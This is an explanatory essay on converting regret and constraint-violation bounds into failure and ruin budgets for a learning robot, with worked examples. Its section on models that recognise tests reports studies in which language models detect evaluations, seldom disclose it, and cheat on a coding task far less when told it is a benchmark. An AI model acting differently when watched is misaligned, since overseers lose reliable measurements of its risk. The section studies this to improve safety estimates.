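Data from related systems are easy to obtain but may not reflect how the new system will be used. Researchers at OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five recent models write new final answers. Because people's use of AI has changed and older conversations might not bring out the same failures, the researchers compared failure rates in 19 categories with their best estimates of the rates in actual use. In a sample of this size, a category with no failures would have a rate below about 3 in 100,000. That bound applies to conversations like those in WildChat, and current users may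 ask for riskier things.

Expert judgement can fill the remaining gap, but the company should disclose how much the answer depends on it. Suppose the experts' opinion carries as much weight as 1,000 imaginary failures, one of them terminal. Their estimate of q starts at 1/1,000 and falls only to 1/1,005 after the robot has used up its five failures without terminal harm. The budget therefore depends almost entirely on what the experts believed at the start, so a useful panel would report its pessimistic values of q and how likely it thinks they are.

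### Models that recognise tests

Estimates from tests assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. That is reasonable for a robot's brakes, but language models can often detect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relies on what it writes will miss most cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

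A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2, it searched the model's internal activity for signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without the size and direction of the effect, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

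A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single environment, but it suggests that a correction worked out for one model may not suit its successor.

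Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did affect its performance, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than its awareness of being tested, and an operator cannot assume that multiplying every test result by a safety factor gives a cautious estimate.

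Running 300,000 tests instead of 3,000 reduces the error due to chance but not the bias. If tests understate q by a factor of five, which is about the ratio between peralice's two cheating rates for Fable 5.2, a measured value of 1/1,000 means a true value of 1/200. Five failures would then carry a 2.5% risk of terminal harm, and the budget for a 0.5% tolerance would again be one failure.

The operator needs to compare tests with real use to measure the bias. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this also applies to indirect methods, such as reading a model's internal activity or its written reasoning, because researchers need deployment data to check that those methods work. OpenAI could make its comparison because ordinary failures are common enough in real use to count. For terminal harm, the same comparison would require the outcomes the budget is meant to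 prevent.

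## Converting a regret bound into a ruin bound

The delivery company has a budget of five failures, given q = 1/1,000 and a 0.5% tolerance. Suppose a developer offers it a learning algorithm with a proven bound on regret. Regret and the failure budget are both totals, so the company can convert one into the other, but only if the regret bound is small enough and covers the failures that the budget counts.

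### The sum of the hazards

The conversion uses the hazards h_t, the conditional chances of terminal harm at each step. They are random, because they depend on what the learner happens to observe and do. If E[…] is the average over all possible runs and N_T is the number of failures in T steps, then

P(terminal harm by step T) ≤ E[h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T] ≤ q × E[N_T]

The proof uses an imagined run in which the learner carries on to step T after a terminal harm, as if the harm had been an ordinary failure. A regret theorem that assumes a recoverable environment can apply to this run, which matches the real one until the harm occurs.

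1. Terminal harm ends the real run, so it can happen at only one step. The probability that it happens by step T is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the probability that it happens at exactly that step.
2. To find the probability for step t, average h_t over the histories in which no terminal harm has occurred, counting the others as zero. Including the other histories can only raise this average, so the probability is at most E[h_t]. Adding up the steps gives the first inequality.
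3. Terminal harm requires a failure, and each failure turns terminal with probability at most q, whatever came before. So h_t is at most q times the probability of a failure at step t.
4. The probabilities of failure, averaged over histories and added up over the steps, equal E[N_T]. This gives the second inequality.

The proof does not require failures to be independent. The product of survival chances that Plaut and colleagues use doesn't require this either, because each factor is conditional on survival so far. The sum is nearly as tight as the product when the risk is small, but for a thousand failures the sum gives a useless bound of 100%, while the product gives 63%.

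A regret bound helps only if it limits E[N_T], the expected number of failures. If every failure adds at least k units of regret and no step has negative regret, E[N_T] is at most the expected regret divided by k. In the running example, k = 1. If the robot's reward mostly measured speed, and passing too close to a pedestrian added only 0.1 units of regret, a regret of 5 could include 50 failures. If some steps had negative regret, good deliveries could offset failures in the total, a problem that also arises between whole episodes in constrained learning.

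Many theorems limit regret with high probability instead of on average. If a learner makes at most B failures with probability 1 − δ, its chance of terminal harm is at most qB + δ. The δ is added because the theorem doesn't limit failures in the remaining runs, so all of those runs could end in terminal harm. A "99% guarantee" is useless for a tolerance of 0.5%, however small B is, because δ alone is 1%. With δ = 0.1%, the company has 0.4% left, which allows four failures.

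### How slowly failures have to grow

The conversion succeeds if the bound on expected failures stays at or below ε/q = 5 at every horizon the company plans for:

| Bound on expected failures | Passes 5 after | Bound on terminal risk at a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 25 steps | 100% |
| ln T | 148 steps | 1.4% |
| 0.5 ln T | 22,000 steps | 0.69% |
| 0.25 ln T | 485 million steps | 0.35% |
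| 4 | never | 0.4% |

At one step per second, the robot's bound of 0.5 ln T exceeds its budget after about six hours. Halving the constant to 0.25 extends this to 15 years. Learning theorists often omit such constants and write only that regret is "of order log T", but whether the guarantee is useful for a failure budget depends on the constant.

The constant depends on how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions ("arms") with unknown average rewards, and no choice affects what happens later. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) starts from a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins on how often any consistently good learner must choose an inferior arm. With two arms and normally distributed rewards, the minimum is about 2(σ/Δ)² ln T times for large T, where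 Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards and σ is the standard deviation of each arm's rewards.

A bound of 0.5 ln T is therefore possible only if the averages are at least two standard deviations apart. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The constant multiplying ln T is then 200, and the learner makes about 2,800 inferior choices in a million steps. If each were a failure, the company would need a terminal share below about one in 550,000.

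Because the minimum grows without limit, every such learner eventually exceeds any fixed budget. The minimum keeps growing because no finite number of noisy rewards can show for certain which arm is better. The number of mistakes can stay finite when a mistake rules something out for certain. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a controller that has to keep a single quantity small without knowing how the system responds. Each time the quantity exceeds a set level, the range of possible responses shrinks by a constant factor, so the number of such mistakes is limited however long the controller runs. If each failure halved the robot's range of uncertainty, and the robot needed to narrow that range to 1/32 of its original size, it would fail at most five times and meet the budget forever. Help from a mentor is another way to avoid unlimited failures, with regret that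 shrinks to zero.

### Comparison policies that fail

Regret leaves out the comparison policy's own failures, so the company has to add them. If the best available policy fails once in 10,000 steps, it fails 100 times in a million. With q = 1/1,000, that policy has a 9.5% chance of causing terminal harm over the million steps. A learner that copies it from the first step has the same chance, even though its regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues likewise note that a learner can match its mentor without being safe if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

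*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that turns a bound on total regret into a bound on excess harm, the difference in expected harm between the learned policy and the optimal one. This is useful to someone who knows how much harm the optimal policy does. But if "optimal" refers to a mixture of benefit and harm, the optimal policy may accept some harm in exchange for a large benefit. The theorem also concerns the learned policy, so failures during learning need to be counted separately.

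A designer can instead choose a comparison policy for its safety. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) presents an algorithm with a separate regret bound against such a policy. The algorithm works in phases and limits how far it can fall behind the safe policy in each one. For the robot, the safe policy might be to drive at walking pace and stop whenever a person is near. This bound suits a ruin calculation better than regret against the most profitable policy, but it still grows logarithmically, so the company again needs to know the constant.

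Including terminal harm in the reward with an enormous penalty does not tighten the bound on the chance of harm, because regret bounds generally scale with the range of possible rewards. A penalty of M makes the regret bound M times larger, and the company has to divide by M to get back to a probability, so the two factors cancel. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that standard bandit algorithms rely on bounded rewards, or at least bounded expected rewards, to limit the loss from any single step. It drops this assumption because one action can be catastrophic in safety-critical settings.

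### What the repair fund needs to know

The average number of failures is enough to bound the chance of terminal harm. For a given average, that chance is lower if the number of failures varies between runs, because terminal harm can happen only once. If each failure has a 0.1% chance of causing terminal harm, a learner that always fails five times has a 0.5% chance of terminal harm. One that fails 5,000 times in one run out of a thousand, and never in the others, has the same average number of failures but only a 0.1% chance of terminal harm.

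The repair fund is different, because those 5,000 failures could bankrupt the company. If the company knows only the average total loss, it has to use Markov's inequality, which says that the chance of a non-negative total exceeding x is at most the average divided by x. For a learner with 1,000 expected losses and a 0.5% tolerance for ruin, this requires a fund of 1,000/0.005 = 200,000 times the average loss. If the losses arrived independently at a steady rate, with exponentially distributed sizes, about 1,120 times the average loss would be enough. The first figure is so much larger because the average alone doesn't rule out a learner that usually loses nothing but loses that entire fund in one run out of 200.

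The timing of losses also matters if the fund has an income. Suppose the learner causes √t losses by step t, each costing one unit, and the company pays in 0.001 units per step. After a million steps, income and losses both total 1,000 units, so the fund is back at its starting balance. But after 250,000 steps, the learner has caused 500 losses and the company has paid in only 250 units, so the fund has to start with at least 250. Learners typically make most of their mistakes early, before much income has arrived, so a bound on the final total tends to understate the capital the fund needs.

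*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* proves that, in its control problem, regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the worst peak has no limit. Conversely, the controller with the lowest possible worst-case peak has regret that grows in proportion to time. Someone who chose between controllers by their regret could therefore reject the safest one.

Without income, the balance never recovers, so it is lowest at time T and a bound at that time is enough. With income, the company needs a bound that holds at all times at once. It can get one by dividing its tolerance among its checks of the balance. For monthly checks over ten years, each check would get 0.5%/120, or about 0.004%. The fund should also hold one month's income in reserve at each check, because the balance could have been lower by that much earlier in the month.

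The word "regret" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, distinguish empirical regret, which uses the rewards actually received, from pseudo-regret, which multiplies the number of times the learner chose each inferior arm by that arm's average shortfall. The two differ by the random noise in the rewards. A learner that always chooses the best arm has zero pseudo-regret, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step, after a million steps it has a 0.5% chance of being at least about 2,600 units short of its expected total reward.

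Most theorems on the distribution of regret concern pseudo-regret, because noise would otherwise hide the effect of the learner's choices. Pseudo-regret suits the terminal budget, since realised and expected failures have the same average. But the repair fund has to pay for the failures that actually happen, so the company must add an allowance for noise. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* makes this step explicit by first bounding the gap between realised and expected regret.

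### Why good bandit algorithms sometimes fail badly

Markov's inequality would be needlessly pessimistic if learners rarely strayed far from their average regret. Fan and Glynn prove that some of the best-known algorithms stray about as far as the inequality allows. They call an algorithm optimised if its expected regret reaches the minimum set by Lai and Robbins. For normally distributed rewards and many other continuous ones, every optimised algorithm satisfies

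P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1 as T grows. An optimised algorithm therefore has a chance of roughly 1/T of suffering linear regret, which means choosing the wrong arm for a fixed share of the whole run. Markov's inequality allows a chance of about ln T/T, which is hardly more.

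The proof compares the real world, in which arm A is better than arm B, with an alternative world in which A is much worse. Let d(x, y) measure how strongly, on average, one reward from an arm with mean x counts as evidence against a mean of y. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², d(x, y) = (x − y)²/(2σ²). Let a and b be the true means of A and B, and let a′ be the mean of A in the alternative world.

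1. In the alternative world, the learner soon gives up on A. It tries A only about ln T/d(a′, b) times and chooses B almost always.
2. In the real world, A can produce the same disappointing rewards by bad luck. Each one multiplies the probability by about e^(−d(a′, a)), so the probability of the whole series is about T raised to the power −d(a′, a)/d(a′, b).
3. The learner sees the same evidence in both worlds and acts the same way. In the real world, this means choosing the worse arm almost always.
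4. The further a′ lies below both true means, the closer the ratio in step 2 gets to 1. The probability of linear regret is therefore at least about 1/T.

The disaster takes only about ln T unlucky rewards from the best arm, because the learner then stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. Overrating a bad arm is much less dangerous. The learner would keep choosing that arm and seeing its rewards, so the error could last only if those rewards stayed unusually high for a large share of the run, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn confirm this asymmetry by showing that, in runs with large regret, the inferior arms have almost always given their usual average rewards.

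The tail is lighter when failures are yes-or-no events, as they often are. Suppose the robot chooses between a safe route that fails on one trip in 1,000 and a risky route that fails on one in 100. It uses KL-UCB, an optimised algorithm that estimates each route's success rate as the highest value compatible with its record, then takes the route with the higher estimate. The algorithm allows more optimistic estimates as time passes, so it eventually returns to a neglected route.

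If the first trip on the safe route fails, which has a one in a thousand chance, KL-UCB does not try that route again until about trip 100. If the first two attempts fail, a one in a million chance, it waits until about trip 10,000, and if the first three fail, a one in a billion chance, until about trip 1,000,000. The probability of spending x trips on the risky route because of these failures therefore falls as x^(−1.5), which agrees with Fan and Glynn's formula for yes-or-no rewards. After three failures, the robot spends about a million trips on the risky route and fails about 10,000 times instead of 1,000.

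A chance of one in a billion, or even one in a million, is small beside a tolerance of 0.5%. For a single robot in a well-understood setting, the average number of failures usually matters more than the tails. Tails matter when the tolerance is tiny, when many robots learn separately, or when the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. Fan and Glynn's results hold only on a logarithmic scale, which does not distinguish 0.1/x or 100/x from 1/x, so they cannot be used to calculate the exact size of a fund.

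A regret bound can fail most badly when its assumptions are wrong. If rewards are normally distributed with twice the variance that KL-UCB assumes, the probability of regret above x falls only as x^(−1/2), and the expected number of inferior choices grows at least nearly as fast as √T instead of ln T. If the variance is right but successive rewards have a correlation of 0.5, that number grows at least nearly as fast as T^(2/3). A robot that meets several days of fog in a row has correlated rewards, so the company cannot rely even on a bound on expected regret until it has checked the bound's assumptions.

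This tail comes from far too many losses, which may each be small, rather than from a few enormous ones. Limiting the size of each loss therefore helps little, but the tail can be removed directly by limiting the number of failures.

### What lighter tails cost

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. If KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of regret above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). The learner returns sooner to an arm that had an unlucky start, and it tolerates a variance up to 1 + b times the assumed one. Expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can achieve the lighter tail across all such problems with a smaller increase in expected regret.

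If a learning system can cause both repairable and terminal failures, doubling exploration protects the repair fund against a disastrous run but uses up the terminal budget sooner, because it doubles the expected number of failures. The bound rises from 0.5 ln T to ln T, so a terminal budget of five lasts 148 steps instead of 22,000. The company should seek a lighter tail only if it can do the additional exploration where failures are rarely terminal, such as in a fenced yard.

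Simchi-Levi and colleagues map the trade-off for much lighter tails. They let expected regret in any fixed environment grow as T^β, with β between 0 and 1, and find the smallest achievable probability of a large regret. If the algorithm knows the horizon T in advance, this probability is roughly e^(−T^β). If it does not, the best possible is roughly e^(−x^β), where x is the size of the regret. For a million steps and a regret of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

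| Growth of expected regret | Expected regret | Chance of a regret of 10,000, horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 14 | a power of 1/T | a power of 1/T |
| T^(1/4) | 32 | e^(−32) | e^(−10) |
| T^(1/2) | 1,000 | e^(−1,000) | e^(−100) |

The individual entries are unreliable because the constants are missing, but comparing them is informative. Moving from ln T to T^(1/4) makes a disastrous run extremely unlikely but slightly more than doubles the average regret. If each unit of regret is a failure, the bound on terminal harm rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

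Their algorithms achieve these tails by changing the bonus that a learner adds to an arm's average reward when it has little data on the arm. A standard bonus is proportional to √(ln T/n) after n tries. Theirs replaces ln T with a quantity that grows roughly as T^β, subject to a cap that limits regret in the hardest environments. With the larger bonus, the learner returns to a neglected arm much sooner.

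Knowing the horizon helps because the algorithm can use the full bonus from the start. With T = 1,000,000 and β = 1/4, T^β is 32. An algorithm that doesn't know T has to use the current step instead, which gives only 3 at step 100, so it has less protection against bad luck at the beginning, when bad luck does the most harm. A company that fixes an end date for its trial gains this protection, but it needs to redo the calculation if it later extends the trial.

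The advantage disappears if the designer limits only the expected regret in the worst environment. If that regret grows as T^α, with α at least 1/2, the lowest achievable probability of regret above x is roughly e^(−x/T^(1−α)), whether or not the algorithm knows T. The designer can therefore have both the best possible growth rate for expected regret, √T, and a light tail. The conflict between low expected regret and a light tail arises when the designer demands very low regret in every easy environment, because the learner must then quickly abandon arms that look bad.

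*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends these results beyond the simplest bandits, with upper limits on the tail for all bounded rewards and some heavy-tailed ones. When rewards can take only finitely many known values, as when failures are graded none, minor or serious, it gives the exact rate at which the tail falls. For bounded rewards in general, a gap remains between the known upper and lower limits.

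Learners whose actions change their surroundings are harder to analyse. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) gives the first bounds on the whole tail of the regret distribution for a standard kind of learner that starts each episode from the same state. These bounds limit the probability that regret exceeds any given size, whereas the usual theorem bounds regret only at one confidence level fixed in advance. A tuning parameter lets the designer accept higher average regret in return for a lighter tail.

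Their constants are still far too large for a failure budget. In a small environment with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, where the best action beats the next best by at least 0.1, their bound begins to fall only at regret levels above 177 million. Regret can't exceed 10 per episode, so the theorem gives no information about the first 17 million episodes.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

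Suppose a developer claims that, with probability 99.9%, a robot's regret over its first 10,000 steps will be at most 2 ln T. The company can judge the claim in this order:

1. **Failures.** Find the least regret that a failure can cost, and divide the bound by it. Reject the bound if gains elsewhere can cancel failures. Suppose here that each failure costs one unit and no step has negative regret.
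2. **Comparison policy.** Add the comparison policy's own failures over the same period. Suppose the developer can show that it has none.
3. **Period.** Check that the guarantee covers the learning itself, up to the planned end date, and not only the final policy.
4. **Assumptions.** Compare the assumed variance, independence and range of rewards with operating records. If failures cluster in bad weather and the proof assumes independence, the guarantee doesn't apply.
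5. **Constants.** Insist on a number. Here, 2 ln 10,000 is about 18.4 failures.
6. **Repair fund.** Ask for a bound on realised losses that holds at all times together. If the developer has only an average, use Markov's inequality, and only for a fund without income.
7. **Terminal harm.** Multiply the number of failures by a cautious value of q and add the chance that the guarantee fails. With q = 1/1,000, the result is 1.84% + 0.1%, nearly four times the tolerance of 0.5%. The company could accept the learner for only seven steps, or it could make each failure less dangerous, for example by lowering the robot's speed until q is below about 1 in 4,600.

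## Reading the violation guarantees of constrained learning

A regret bound is a poor failure budget when good deliveries can offset failures. Constrained learning avoids this by recording safety costs separately from rewards. In its standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, the learner seeks the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost per episode stays within a limit, b. A learner in an unfamiliar environment will sometimes exceed the limit, and theorists call the total excess its violation.

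For the delivery robot, an episode can be one delivery and the cost the number of failures during it. With b = 0.1, the company tolerates an average of one failure per ten deliveries. The expected cost is an average over a delivery's possible outcomes, so a policy can meet the limit and still fail three times on a bad day.

### Soft and hard violation

Let J_i be the expected cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode i. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two totals, which for costs over K episodes are:

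Soft violation = max(0, (J₁ − b) + (J₂ − b) + … + (J_K − b))

Hard violation = max(0, J₁ − b) + max(0, J₂ − b) + … + max(0, J_K − b)

Soft violation lets episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it, while hard violation adds up only the excesses. Suppose the robot makes 500 deliveries with an expected cost of 0.2 and 500 with an expected cost of 0. Half the deliveries are 0.1 above the limit and half are 0.1 below it, so the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 50. If the robot continues this way, its hard violation grows in proportion to K while its soft violation stays near zero. Soft violation never exceeds hard violation, so a bound on hard violation limits both.

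How much the cancellation matters depends on what the cost measures. If a dosing program gives half its patients too much of a drug and half too little, the low doses do not help the patients who received an overdose. If the cost is a count of failures, cancellation is harmless as long as the run is completed. The robot's 1,000 deliveries include 100 failures on average, the same as 1,000 deliveries exactly at the limit. But if the risky deliveries come first and the company stops after 500, it will have had an average of 100 failures instead of the 50 that the limit allows.

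For a failure budget, the limit itself is often a bigger problem than the violation:

Expected failures ≤ K·b + soft violation ≤ K·b + hard violation

A learner with no violation of either kind can still fail 100 times in 1,000 deliveries at b = 0.1. The company needs expected failures to be at most ε/q = 5, so b can be at most 0.005 for that many deliveries.

### Violation that grows with the number of episodes

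*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) presents an algorithm whose hard violation grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. The best earlier rate was K^(3/4). The algorithm needs a description of states and actions in which the transitions, rewards and costs are all linear. It must also see the full reward and cost functions after each episode, so the robot would have to find out after every delivery what every other route would have cost. If the costs are random but their averages stay fixed, a modified version can learn them from only the routes the robot takes.

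The algorithm does not need Slater's condition, the common assumption that some policy stays below the limit by a positive margin. The company can therefore set b = 0, as long as some policy never fails. Since costs cannot be negative, soft and hard violation then both equal the expected number of failures. Even if the constant in front of √K were 1, the bound would exceed five failures after 25 deliveries.

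Some violation bounds leave out part of the learner's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues study a learner that must try random actions, alongside the policy it is improving, to discover a useful description of its environment. Hard violation over K rounds grows as √K if only the improved policies count, but the best rate they obtain is K^(7/8) if the random actions count too. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, including the random actions raises the bound from 100 to about 3,200. In practice, the learner may also have to follow its current policy for a while in each round to reach a typical state, and neither bound counts all of those steps. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

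Cancellation often comes from the way an algorithm enforces the limit. Many algorithms put a price on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it after each episode:

New price = max(0, old price + η × (cost − b))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight usually starts at zero, so the learner exceeds the limit until the weight has risen far enough. Episodes below the limit then lower the weight, so later excesses are penalized less.

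Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, instead calculate the penalty weight from scratch each round, using the current cost estimates. The weight is zero if the learner's preferred mix of actions is within the limit. Otherwise, it is just high enough to bring the estimated cost down to the limit, or the highest permitted weight if even that is not enough.

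They tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a supervisor picks a controller for each episode. For a quadrotor (a small four-rotor drone), the supervisor had six controllers and a limit of 1.75 cm on the average overshoot above the target height. For a building, it had eight thermostat schedules and a daily limit of 10 kelvin-hours of discomfort, equivalent to ten hours at one degree outside the comfortable range. The new method had 6 to 9 times less hard violation than two older methods that use running totals, and it finished with the lowest regret. On the quadrotor, it settled within 1,000 episodes, while the older methods took about 10,000 and incurred more than half of their violation in that period.

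This is a large practical improvement, but the bound on violation still grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The method also needs a model that can represent the true costs, and a known safety margin from which to set the maximum penalty for violations. When Pandit and colleagues deliberately set that maximum too low for the building, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day for the whole run, almost three times the limit. Even when the method works and the average overshoot is 1.75 cm, a single flight can still hit a ceiling 3 cm above its target. Another version applies the limit separately to each set of starting conditions, but it still averages over the learner's random choices and any disturbances during the flight.

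### Zero violation with a known safe policy

A learner can avoid violation altogether if it starts with a policy that is already safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes that the learner has such a policy and knows an upper bound β on the policy's expected cost, where β is strictly below the limit b. With a chosen high probability, the algorithm then meets the limit in every episode, including while it explores.

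The algorithm does this by tossing a weighted coin before each episode to decide between the safe policy and an exploratory one. If w is a cautious upper estimate of the exploratory policy's cost, and w is above the limit, then

Chance of using the safe policy = (w − b)/(w − β)

Suppose b = 0.004, β = 0.002 and the exploratory policy might fail once per delivery, so w = 1. The robot then explores on about one delivery in 500. Its expected number of failures per delivery is 0.998 × 0.002 + 0.002 × 1 ≈ 0.004, which is the limit. But this average includes the random choice of whether to explore. When the robot does explore, it may be almost certain to fail, and the episode still counts as having zero violation.

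The guarantee can meet a budget of five failures if the company sets the limit low enough. If the guarantee holds with probability 99.9%, the 0.5% tolerance allows four expected failures, or b = 0.004 over 1,000 deliveries. The company also has to know that its safe policy fails at most once in 500 deliveries. About 1,500 failure-free deliveries would support that claim with 95% confidence, but they have to come from outside the trial.

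With a limit this strict, the robot may learn very little. The regret bound includes a term of about √K/ρ, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. Costs cannot be negative, so ρ is at most 0.004 here and the term is at least 7,900. If a delivery can earn at most one unit, regret over 1,000 deliveries cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound does not guarantee that the robot improves at all. Zuo and Stradi reduce this regret by having the learner first search for a policy with a larger margin, then use it as the safe option, which allows more exploration. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the margin.

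Without a known safe policy, an earlier algorithm called CV-OPS keeps total violation at about 1/ρ⁴, which hardly grows with the number of episodes. This total can still be far too large for a failure budget. Ignoring constants, it is 16 when ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 when ρ = 0.1.

All four recent methods limit an expected cost, and none of them limits the number of failures on a single run:

| Method | Hard violation over K episodes | What the limit applies to | Budget of five failures |
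|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | About √K | Expected cost of each policy | Not met in a long run |
| Zhou and colleagues | About √K, or K^(7/8) with exploration | Expected cost of each policy | Not met in a long run |
| Pandit and colleagues | About √K | Expected cost, over all starting conditions or for each | Not met in a long run |
| Zuo and Stradi | Zero, with high probability | Expected cost in each episode, including the coin toss | Met on average if b is about 4/K |

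### At least some failures for every unknown

The known safe policy supplies information that a learner may be unable to get without failing. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) shows how many failures it can take to get such information. In its model, some actions are invalid and the learner does not know which. An invalid action sends the learner to an absorbing state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Each attempt reveals an exact score that is positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. The score is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights the learner has to discover.

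If an episode has H steps and the learner plays K episodes, its expected regret in the worst environment is at least

(H/4) × min(K, d − 1)

The proof also gives a minimum number of failures:

1. Put the learner in front of N = d − 1 doors, of which only one is valid. The valid door leads to a reward of H over the episode and the others lead to nothing, so each failure costs exactly H in regret.
2. Choose the valid door at random. A wrong door gives the same score wherever the valid one is, so a failure rules out that door and reveals nothing else.
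3. After t attempts, the learner has therefore missed the valid door with probability at least (N − t)/N. Adding these probabilities over N or more episodes gives at least (N − 1)/2 expected failures. For shorter runs, the total is at least a quarter of the number of episodes.

Even the best learner fails five times on average with 11 doors and about 50 times with 100. With 100 doors, a robot that has to stop at its fifth failure has a 95% chance of stopping before it finds the valid door.

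Failures also have an upper limit. A learner that never takes an action it could have known to be invalid fails at most d times, regardless of how many actions are possible, because each failure settles one more unknown dimension. If the validity of 1,000 manoeuvres depends on five unknown weights, such a robot fails at most five times, however long it runs. A company that can describe its robot's manoeuvres with a few well-chosen features may therefore avoid more failures than one that looks for a better exploration schedule. The limit holds only if scores are exact, because one noisy score would not settle a dimension.

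Reboul and colleagues also give an example in which lower regret doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. Some doors lead to a long corridor where the learner earns reward at each step, and at the end it can test the same choices as at the start. A wrong choice at the end loses the learner one unit of reward instead of H. A learner that tests at the end can therefore have much lower regret, even if it makes just as many invalid choices.

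The absorbing state in this model lasts only until the next episode. If it were permanent, the learner would get a single attempt, and with 100 doors its chance of survival would be 1%.

The number of failures is similarly limited when unsafe actions fail only sometimes. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues consider a learner that discards an action after its first failure. If safe actions never fail, the learner keeps all of them and fails at most once for each unsafe action. It may try an unsafe action many times before discarding it, about 100 times on average if the action fails once in 100 attempts.

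The number of failures rises sharply if the company tolerates occasional ones, because one failure no longer proves that an action is unsafe. Suppose it wants to discard actions that fail more than 10% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of discarding one that fails 5% of the time or less. Discarding each unsafe action then takes up to 146 attempts on average, according to Castellano and colleagues' bound. For an action just above the 10% threshold, about 15 of those attempts would fail, which is three times the robot's whole budget.

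### Damage budgets that hold on every run

A limit can also apply to every possible run rather than to the average across runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires total damage to stay at or below a chosen budget with probability one. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none. If a unit of damage is a failure, a budget of five means that no run has a sixth failure.

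To follow such a rule, the learner has to track how much of the budget remains. In an example from Castellano and colleagues, an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a budget of five, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. A policy that depends only on the agent's position cannot follow this plan, because the agent is in the same position each time it chooses. Castellano and colleagues therefore make the remaining budget part of the state.

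They compare this with a policy that limits expected damage to five. It goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, so it causes more than five units of damage in about a third of runs and more than 20 in about 2%. Both policies cause five units on average, so they have the same bound on terminal harm. But the company can enforce the strict budget by counting failures on one robot, and the repair fund never has to pay for more than five.

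The learner also needs to know which actions it can still afford. The minimal budget, k*(s, a), is the smallest remaining budget with which it can take action a in state s and be certain of never overspending later. It satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The formula takes the maximum because the budget has to cover the worst outcome, and the minimum because the learner can choose its next action. An algorithm finds k* by setting every value to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. The result is called a fixed point. Starting from zero matters because adding the same number to every value gives another fixed point, and the minimal budget is the smallest.

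Suppose the robot can leave its depot by an alley or by the pavement. The alley may cause one failure and leads to a courtyard, where the only exit is a gate that may cause another. The pavement causes no failure itself but occasionally leads to roadworks, which may cause one. The calculation takes two rounds, and a third confirms the result:

| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
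| Go through the gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass the roadworks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the alley | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
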